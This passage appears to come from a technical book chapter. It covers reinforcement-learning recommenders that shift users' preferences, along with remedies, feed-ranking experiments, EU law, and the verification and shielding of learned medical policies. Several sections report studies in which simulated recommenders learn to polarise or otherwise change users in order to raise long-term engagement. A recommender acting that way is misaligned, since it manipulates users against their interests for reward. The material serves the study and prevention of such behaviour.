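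More ambitious controls let people choose the values they want their feed to reflect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This shows that the two feeds differ, but not that people would be happier with the new one after a month. Epstein and colleagues built a similar browser extension and warn that it could produce feeds that merely echo users' tastes. People may also choose with others in mind. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults' choices for an ideal news feed partly reflected what they thought other people should see.

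Designers can also set a limit on a harmful outcome instead of adding it to the reward. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) rewards lower organ failure scores and lower vasopressor use, while requiring lactate to stay below 8.5 millimoles per litre. With such a limit in the earlier example, the fast treatment would gain nothing from lowering lactate from 4 to 3, so the slow treatment would score higher because of its better survival. But 8.5 is a loose limit, since doctors in the OVISS data typically started vasopressin when lactate was 3.6. A stricter limit would affect more decisions, but there might be no treatment that meets it for the sickest patients.

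A recommender can also focus on the users most at risk. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users. The average can fall even if those users see as much of it as before.

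## Recommenders that change their users

As well as influencing what a user watches next, a recommendation can cause a *preference shift*, a change in what the user likes or believes. If the shift makes users click more, a recommender that maximises long-term clicks is rewarded for causing it.

Suppose a site shows one item at a time, and users click on a neutral item with probability 0.5. A user clicks on the first divisive item they see with probability 0.4, but after seeing it, they click on later divisive items with probability 0.8. Over ten items, neutral content gets 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks on average, while divisive content gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6.

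A learner that maximizes clicks on only the next item shows neutral items. One that maximizes total clicks over the next two items shows divisive ones, because 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks exceeds the 1.0 from neutral items. If the sequence has no fixed end, the learner shows divisive items at any discount factor above 0.25. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the learner having a concept of an opinion. Q-learning raises the value of showing the first divisive item because higher rewards tend to follow, just as it raised the value of giving drug A first because drug B could follow.

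### What learners do to simulated users

Researchers can't observe real preferences directly, so they have studied this problem with simulated users. Each simulation assumes a way that content changes people. Researchers can use it to test whether a learner exploits that effect, but not whether real people change the same way.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news site with several types of user and article. In the simulation, showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the next click.

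The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which 20 networks learn in parallel. Every ten steps, the procedure replaces the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth. It copies an accurate network whether that network has become better at predicting or its users have become easier to predict.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The site usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. When Krueger and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy, population-based training changed users more only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Users' interests drift in this simulation whichever method trains the network, but selecting the best performers can make the drift worse.

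A simpler test shows that a learner can still favor later rewards when its discount factor is zero. One action loses half a point immediately and earns a full point at the next step, so a learner that maximizes only immediate reward should avoid it. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero chose it 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner couldn't observe its previous action and usually repeated it, so it credited the current action with points the previous one had earned.

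Companies also select among recommenders by testing many versions and keeping the most successful. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that this cycle could favour long-term manipulation even if each version optimises only short-term measures.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a learner that does plan ahead. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes users' opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

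Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows each user 30 political articles, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each article from the opposing side multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people. The Q-learning algorithm receives only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked.

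At first, the learned policy shows left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which reveals their leanings. In the second quarter it shows them mainly right-wing articles, although these get few clicks, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It follows the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the simulation doesn't allow to become polarised, get recommendations that match their initial tastes.

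The order makes sense because polarising a user loses clicks at first but can gain more later. Showing a strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44, the recommender makes up the loss after eight such articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with the most successful one. It got about as many clicks as Q-learning. They find it worrying that Q-learning still learned to target users for polarisation when other policies did about as well. But the crude rule also polarises partisan users, without targeting them, because it shows them about three articles from the opposing side. The comparison suggests that targeting added few clicks in this simulation.

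*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents tastes as directions on a circle. Its simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers trained recommenders with PPO, the general-purpose method that did well in the tests on small games.

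They measured engagement using each user's current tastes. They then revalued the same items using the user's initial tastes, and again using the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

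The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would have valued at about zero when they started. The penalised version maximised the sum of all three columns, so it naturally did better on the last two. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 percent, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. A company that cares only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalised version.

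A real company would have to infer its users' tastes from their choices, so the researchers trained a model of users on simulated logs and used it in place of the true user model. Training with this learned model worked nearly as well. In evaluation, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total score as 8.91 instead of 6.33. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a far-sighted learner would act on its incentive to change users, which may not happen on every real platform.

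### Manipulation, persuasion and growth

The divisive item in the opening example could instead be the first lesson in a bread-making course. If seeing it made users keener on later lessons, the probabilities and the best policy could be the same, but few people would call it manipulation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) also point out that changing the story behind the same mathematics can make an influence seem desirable.

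The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues discusses four features that a definition of manipulation might use.

- **Incentive:** changing the person raises the system's reward. This alone is too broad, because a program that chooses maths exercises also gains by changing what students believe.
- **Intent:** the system influences people systematically to achieve some result, not by chance. Without this condition, a single random recommendation could count as manipulation. But nobody has an agreed way to measure intent in a neural network.
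- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them. Someone who knows and agrees is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. But hardly anyone fully understands how a recommender works, so most recommendations are somewhat covert.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Judging this requires a view about which changes are bad and what would have happened otherwise.

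Covertness is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about. A platform could therefore ask users how they want it to influence them. The same paper suggests asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

The two answers may conflict. In an example from the 2024 paper, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Over three recommendations the total is +100, so a recommender that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Asking Bob afterwards doesn't help, because by then he approves.

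Relying only on the first answer can also go wrong. Another user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that maximises what he approved of at the start would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

### Is a "natural" shift a sound baseline?

One way to avoid choosing between these answers is to compare how users change under the recommender with how they would have changed without it. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues approximated this "natural" shift by recommending items at random.

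But removing the recommender could mean several things. Users might see random items or the newest posts, switch to a competitor, or stop using such sites, and each alternative would affect them differently. Even random recommendations depend on the catalogue, so the "natural" user of a site full of angry posts might become angrier.

A natural shift isn't necessarily a good one either. People can become more polarised without an algorithm, and someone who takes up mathematics because of a recommender may be glad of the change. The baseline is easier to defend as a warning sign, which is how the 2022 paper proposes to use it. A large departure from it gives a company reason to investigate, but doesn't show that the change was bad.

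### Three remedies and their weaknesses

The table applies three possible remedies to the choice between ten neutral and ten divisive items.

| What the recommender maximises | Neutral | Divisive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks over ten items | 5 | 7.6 | Divisive |
| The next click only | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neutral |
| Clicks, minus 3 for changing the user | 5 | 4.6 | Neutral |
| Clicks, calculated as if the user hadn't changed | 5 | 4 | Neutral |

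All three remedies work here, but small changes to the example defeat each of them.

**Short horizons.** A recommender that optimizes only for the next click may still change its users by accident when it explores. If one recommendation in 20 is a divisive item chosen at random, 40 percent of users see at least one within ten items. After seeing one, these users click on divisive items with probability 0.8, so the recommender switches to divisive content for them.

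Some influence also pays off immediately and does harm later. Clickbait attracts clicks now but makes users trust the site less, so a longer horizon can discourage it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also prove that a longer horizon can encourage influence in a simple case where users can change only once and permanently. If changed users bring in more reward per step than unchanged users ever could, a sufficiently long horizon always makes it optimal to change them, so no single horizon is safe against both problems.

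**Penalties.** A penalty of 3 is enough to make neutral content score higher than divisive content over ten items, but not over 20. Over 20 items, neutral content earns 10 clicks and divisive content earns 15.6, or 12.6 after the penalty. The penalty also has to be measured against some baseline. It discourages the bread course as much as the divisive content.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes fixed limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at each step. The system may not exceed these limits to gain more clicks, but someone still has to choose the baseline preferences and decide how to measure the distance from them.

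**Objectives that ignore influence.** The third remedy gives a recommender no credit for the extra clicks it gets by changing users, though it doesn't punish the recommender for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river, and an ordinary learner pushes the person in to clear the way. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the robot's reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round.

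The designer of a recommender first chooses a default policy and estimates how users' preferences would develop under it. The recommender then gets the reward its choices would have earned if preferences had developed that way. In the opening example, users would have kept clicking on divisive items with probability 0.4, so recommending neutral items earns more reward.

This removes the reward for changing people, but it doesn't stop the recommender from changing them. If users clicked on divisive items with probability 0.6 from the start, the recommender would show them for that reason alone, and users would still change. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

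Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm as a side effect. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many things already influence them, but stability is hard to prove. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical problem with a simple version that uses a fixed model of each user's tastes. A user who independently develops an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on the old model.

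The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, including versions of these three, and finds that each can either reward unwanted influence or be too cautious to be useful. One of the paper's own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the user, before or after any change, would like it at least as much as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

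### Does ranking change attitudes?

Field experiments test whether changing real people's feeds changes their attitudes. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found no effect on polarisation from switching to a chronological feed, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. More recent experiments have found small effects.

In their 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as crime and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

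Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after switching the algorithm off. A chronological feed therefore isn't a clean baseline, since the algorithm may already have influenced whose posts appear in the feed.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down in users' feeds. People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale,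 while those who saw more rated it about two points cooler.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, using data from 9,386 people over six months. One ranking favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to interest both sides.

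On average, these rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The overall measure of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. It was one of ten main outcomes, enough that one could reach the 0.05 significance level by chance, but the similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes that less likely.

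Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes. The rankings didn't improve well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

Experiments like these may miss effects on a whole population. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a recommender can influence whom people follow, and that moving some posts down for a short time doesn't undo this. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people might also start writing different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this would increase the effects of their rankings.

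A change in the recommender can also look like a change in the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects. If a recommender has underestimated someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows that topic and so collects little data that could correct the mistake. An experiment that shows the topic more often produces new data, and the recommender may keep showing it afterwards. The user then clicks on the topic more often even if their tastes haven't changed.

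### Have real recommenders learned to exploit this?

The feed experiments show that a ranking can change users' attitudes, but not that a recommender has learned to change them to increase its reward. Showing this would require evidence that changed users bring in more reward later, and that the recommender selects some items because of that effect. X's algorithm may promote conservative activists simply because their posts get more immediate engagement.

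The evidence on real platforms is indirect. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues noted that companies had needed to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait in their rankings. This suggests that recommenders may have learned to exploit such content for immediate engagement, although what people choose to post and share could also explain its spread. Carroll and colleagues concluded that nobody could rule out that recommenders learn to manipulate people. These observations fall well short of showing that a recommender has carried out a plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

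Outside researchers can rarely investigate further. Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code by 2023, but not the trained models that predict engagement. Companies have more access but little reason to publish results that would damage their reputation.

Most of the large recommenders described earlier plan ahead very little, which limits how far they could pursue a long-term strategy. But some companies reward their recommenders for long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that rewarding recommendations for users' later behaviour increased both engagement and retention at Pinterest. An A/B test can't show whether such a gain comes from serving users' existing tastes better or from changing them.

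The definition by Kasirzadeh and Evans suggests a more direct test. A company could train the same recommender twice, once on simulated users whose preferences respond to recommendations and once on simulated users whose preferences don't, and compare what it recommends. Any consistent difference would identify recommendations that depend on changing the user. The test would be only as good as the simulated users, but it wouldn't expose real people to a policy that might manipulate them.

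### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Every year they must assess whether their services, including their recommenders, create serious risks to, for example, elections, mental health or children's well-being. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

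Most users keep the default settings, so the right to a feed without profiling probably protects few people in practice. The duty to reduce risks may require a company to change the default, which can affect everyone.

The European Commission has applied these rules to addictive design. In 2024 it investigated a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded people for watching and liking videos, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

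The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a recommender that learned a harmful strategy without anyone intending it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was adopted, argues that a system can count as having intent without reasoning as a person does, if it systematically manipulates people to achieve an outcome. On that reading, the ban could cover a recommender that regularly polarises users to get more clicks, if the harm is serious enough, but not one that does so by chance. The Digital Services Act largely avoids this question, because it requires large platforms to deal with serious risks from their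 recommenders whether or not anyone intended them.

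## What can be proved about a policy when the dynamics are unknown

*Formal verification* is the search for mathematical proofs, which can cover every situation of a given kind, whereas a test covers only the situations someone tried. What researchers can prove about a learned policy depends on whether the claim is about the policy alone or also about the patients, users or opponents who respond to it.

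### One decision or a whole course of treatment

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes *step-wise* verification, which checks single decisions, from *multi-step* verification, which checks everything that could follow from them.

A step-wise check needs a set of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. For example, a hospital might require that an insulin policy never advise more than 2 units when glucose is low, between 3 and 4 millimoles per litre. The policy is a neural network, which is a long formula whose numbers are all known, so a program can check this requirement without a model of the patient.

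One common method calculates upper and lower limits for each part of the formula. Suppose that for low glucose, g, between 3 and 4, the network computes the dose as twice the difference between g − 2 and g − 2.5. The true dose is always 1 unit. But g − 2 lies between 1 and 2, and g − 2.5 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so treating the two parts separately shows only that the dose is at most 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 units. Splitting the glucose range at 3.5 and checking each half lowers the limit to 2 units, which proves the requirement. Large networks can need enormous numbers of splits, and Marzari and colleagues note that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with network size.

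Other methods search for a single input that breaks the rule, which gives developers a specific failure to fix. Others try to map all such inputs. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found about 90 percent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

A policy can pass such a check and still harm patients. Suppose a policy gives 2 units of insulin every hour while glucose is above 7, and each dose takes effect all at once after two hours. A patient who starts at 9 gets two doses before the first takes effect. If each unit lowers glucose by 1, the patient's glucose falls to 7 and then to 5. If each unit lowers it by 1.5 in another patient, that patient's glucose falls to 6 and then to 3. The second patient now has dangerously low blood sugar, even though the policy never gave insulin when glucose was low.

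Multi-step verification could reveal this by calculating every glucose level a patient might reach, but it requires a model of how patients respond to insulin. Most multi-step methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately estimated, and their bounds get looser as the number of steps increases.

### Why samples alone can't certify success

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) studied what sampling alone can prove about the claim that a policy reaches its goal with probability one, however long it takes. Sampling means taking an action in a state and seeing which state follows.

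When the dynamics are known, a *certificate* called a ranking supermartingale can prove that a policy reaches its goal. It gives each state a number that is never negative. Until the policy reaches the goal, the current state's number must fall at every step by at least some fixed amount on average. The average can't keep falling by that amount forever without becoming negative, so the policy must eventually reach the goal with probability 1.

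Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20 percent chance of coming off it each day and otherwise stays the same. The certificate assigns 5 to being on the ventilator and 0 to the goal of being off it. After one day the average value is 0.8 × 5 = 4, a fall of 1, so the certificate is valid.

Now suppose that nobody knows the daily chance and that no patient in the records has come off the ventilator. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, every patient in this simplified example comes off it eventually. If the chance is zero, none ever does. The records look the same in both cases. The number of samples that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success is

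n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If a transition has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each independent trial, a researcher needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For any sample size fixed in advance, a decisive transition could be rare enough to be missed.

Akshay and colleagues conclude from a three-state example with the same structure that no method can learn a certificate, or check a proposed one, using a number of samples that depends only on the number of states and actions and the required confidence. Their argument about learning has a gap, because it assumes that a learner can't produce a valid certificate before seeing the decisive transition. In the ventilator example, a learner could guess the numbers 5 and 0, which are valid for any chance above zero. The learner couldn't know that the guess was right, so the conclusion about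 checking still holds. A hospital would need that check before relying on a certificate.

Hospital records fall far short of these sample sizes. The AI Clinician's data contain an average of about ten examples per combination of state and dose. If an outcome never occurred in ten cases, its probability could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### What a known minimum probability restores

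The obstacle disappears if someone knows a minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. If p_min is 0.01, then 299 samples without a particular transition are enough to rule it out with 95 percent confidence. A learner can then estimate the dynamics, calculate the expected number of steps to the goal from each state, and use those numbers as the certificate. In the ventilator example, the expected time is five days, which is where the number 5 came from.

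The estimated probabilities will be slightly wrong, so the certificate might fail for the true probabilities. Akshay and colleagues prove that it remains valid if B × η is less than 1, where B is the longest expected time to the goal and η is the total error in the estimated probabilities. Suppose B is 5 days and the true daily chance of coming off the ventilator is 15 percent, not the estimated 20 percent. The probabilities of leaving and of staying are each wrong by 0.05, so η is 0.1 and B × η is 0.5. The certificate is still valid, but its number falls by 0.75 a day instead of 1.

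But the number of samples that Akshay and colleagues need for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. If p_min is 0.1 and the goal is three steps away, the total error must be at most about 0.00002. Estimating even one probability near 0.5 that precisely would take more than 500 million samples. The researchers leave open whether a better method could avoid this. Their certificates were valid in all seven small test environments, but the condition guaranteed this in only four. They could confirm the other three only because they knew the true probabilities.

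In medicine, it is hard to establish a minimum probability for the possible outcomes of a treatment. A severe allergic reaction may follow one dose in 100,000, and nothing in physiology rules out rarer reactions. Grouping rare complications into one state makes that state more likely than any single complication, but its probability could still be tiny for some patients. Komorowski and colleagues discarded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, which removes rare events from the model even though patients can still have them. HeartSteps, the walking app, sets a minimum probability for its own suggestions, but no designer can set one for how people respond.

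Hospitals can avoid the problem by making a more modest claim, for example that at most 1 percent of patients suffer a particular harm within 72 hours. They can make this claim with 95 percent confidence after doctors treat 299 representative patients under the policy and none suffers the harm. They don't need a minimum probability, because the claim allows for harms rarer than 1 percent.

### Guaranteed improvement from existing records

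*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a guarantee that doesn't require trying the policy first. The user chooses a minimum average return and an acceptable error rate, such as 5 percent. The method uses part of the records to propose a policy and the rest to calculate a lower limit on its average return by off-policy evaluation. It accepts the policy only if this limit is above the minimum. The probability of accepting a policy whose true average return is below the minimum is at most the chosen error rate.

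The lower limit can be far below the estimate. In the earlier coin-flip trial with 80 patients, the policy of giving drug A, then B if A failed, had an estimated recovery rate of 0.8. A simple formula for the limit is

lower limit = estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of patients, δ is the error rate and b is the largest possible weighted result, which is 4 in this trial. The limit is 0.8 − 4 × √(ln 20 / 160) = 0.25, so the trial guarantees a recovery rate of only 25 percent. Showing that the policy beats giving B to everyone, which cures 60 percent, would take about 600 patients. After 20 coin-flip decisions, b would be about a million and the limit would be useless. More refined formulas, such as those in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) by the same researchers, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

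The method needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need independent trajectories from the population the policy will serve, the old policy's true action probabilities, and records free of confounding. A website that randomises some of its recommendations can meet these conditions more easily than a hospital. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses similar confidence limits to decide when a newly learned policy is safe to deploy.

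Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the error bound for k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the error rate set for each round. If δ is 5 percent, the bound reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds, so a site that retrains every week would need a much lower δ.

A policy that meets a minimum average return can still harm a minority of patients. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for users to specify unwanted behaviour separately from the main objective. A hospital could, for instance, forbid any increase in episodes of low blood sugar, but it would still have to anticipate the harm and have records that measure it.

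### Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that break a rule. The simplest kind uses a fixed list of rules, such as "no insulin when measured glucose is below 4". Its designers can prove, without a model of the patient, that the system never breaks these rules.

A shield with fixed rules can also make treatment worse. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested one on simulated patients with diabetes in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield overrode a learned policy's advice at set levels of glucose and active insulin, and the results were often worse than with no shield. Large insulin doses given to correct high glucose pushed it too low. Patients were then advised to eat, and their glucose swung widely.

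Some shields go further and limit the total probability of harm over time. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and, even with the best care afterwards, one dose carries a 2 percent risk of harm and another carries 8 percent. The shield lets the policy choose the riskier dose at most half the time, because ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5. It then tracks how much of the allowed risk remains for later decisions.

These risks depend on the unknown dynamics. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore use samples to find a range for each transition probability and assume the most harmful values within those ranges. For example, if 100 samples contain no harm, a 95 percent range still allows a probability of harm of up to 3.6 percent. In simulated tasks, including versions of the game Pac-Man, their shields kept within the risk limit, while shields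 that treated the estimates as exact often exceeded it when samples were scarce. The cautious approach reduced rewards, and with too few samples the researchers sometimes couldn't build a shield at all.

The method used up to 20,000 simulator samples for each combination of state and action. Even 1,000 samples for each of the AI Clinician's 18,750 combinations would come to nearly 19 million, more than 90 times the number of decisions in its training data. The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for those that are. Otherwise it can't rule out small risks that add up. A harm with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step has a 63 percent chance of occurring within 10,000 steps.

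Kwon and colleagues also built a shield that uses predictions of how each patient will respond. They first trained policies with eight methods designed to respect safety limits, using one simulated patient from each group, and tested them on other patients. The share of time in the target glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the methods, and the eighth had performed badly from the start. They then added a neural network that forecasts a patient's glucose for the next two hours, and a shield that penalises doses likely to take it below 4.4 mmol/L. In simulated type 2 patients with insulin pumps, this raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the methods.

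Low glucose begins at 3.9, but the shield acts at 4.4 to leave a margin for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if, for example, the forecast is too high by more than this margin at most 5 percent of the time, a permitted dose keeps glucose above 3.9 for two hours with a probability of at least 95 percent. But nobody can be sure the forecasts will be this accurate for a new patient, and the researchers acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate them. The shield they tested is also less strict than the one in the proof. It makes risky doses less likely without forbidding them, and it doesn't use the forecasts when glucose is between 3.3 and 4.4.

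### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way to calculate how large a safety margin should be. Suppose a program has forecast glucose for 99 patients, and the 95th smallest of its errors was 1.5. For the next patient, the true value will be within 1.5 of the forecast with a probability of at least 95 percent. This works for any forecasting method, though a poor one will have a wide margin. The main assumption is that any of the 100 patients was equally likely to come last. Moving to another hospital or changing the treatment policy can break this assumption.

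Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply the idea to whole trajectories. A learned model predicts the state at each step, and a conformal margin turns each prediction into a region. A verification program then checks whether any region contains an unsafe state. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 random starting states. Even if all of them pass, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 83 percent:

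(1 − √(ln 40 / 4,000)) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

The first factor allows for the limited number of starting states, and the other two reflect the error rates the researchers chose. The formula also assumes the margins are reliable for every starting state, but conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average. In a hospital, the errors could be much larger for an unusual group of patients.

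Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated drones, vehicles and balancing tasks. In one balancing task it guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while rival methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20. Two rival methods did about as well on drone tasks, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) applies a conformal method to recommendation. The system uses a cut-off on the items' scores to remove weak candidates before making a choice. A request counts as a miss if the system removes every good item. After a miss, the system loosens the cut-off for the next request. Otherwise it tightens the cut-off slightly. With a target miss rate of 10 percent, a miss moves the cut-off nine times as far as a success does, so the movements balance when one request in ten is a miss. The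 observed miss rate therefore approaches 10 percent over time however users behave, provided the scores stay within a bounded range.

This guarantee needs very few assumptions, but it covers only an average, so the same tenth of users could get all the misses. In the tests, an item counted as good if a simulator gave it nearly the highest chance of an immediate click or like. A real site has no record of how users would have responded to items it didn't show, so it would need another way to detect misses. The guarantee also doesn't rule out preference shift, because a system that changed a user's tastes would judge later items by the new tastes.

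### Checking the AI Clinician for listed hazards

Researchers can list dangerous decisions and count how often a policy makes them, even when nobody can prove that patients will be safe. Festor and colleagues did this for four hazards in the AI Clinician, using clinical experts' opinions and published research. In the table, central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough sign of how much fluid a patient has in circulation.

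| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.9% |
| Blood pressure of at least 75, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 37.4% |

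Across 984,269 points in the records, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 7 percent fewer. After the researchers retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, it recommended 18,929, 12 percent fewer than the doctors made.

A penalty makes hazardous decisions less attractive but doesn't forbid them. A shield that checked each patient's measurements could block them all, but blocking them might sometimes be harmful. Festor and colleagues mention that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure in patients with a certain complication of bleeding around the brain. They also found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less sick overall. The study counted how often the policy followed the experts' rules but didn't compare what happened to patients after safe and hazardous decisions,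 so the effect on survival is unknown.

### What can be proved in each case

The table separates claims about the policy's own actions from claims that also depend on how the world responds.

| | Treatment | Recommendation | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable from the policy or a shield | Doses stay within set limits | Banned items never appear | Bets are legal and within a stake limit |
| Provable with further assumptions or enough computing power | Average outcome is above a minimum, given suitable randomised records | Average engagement is above a minimum, given suitable randomised records | Largest possible average loss in a two-player game |
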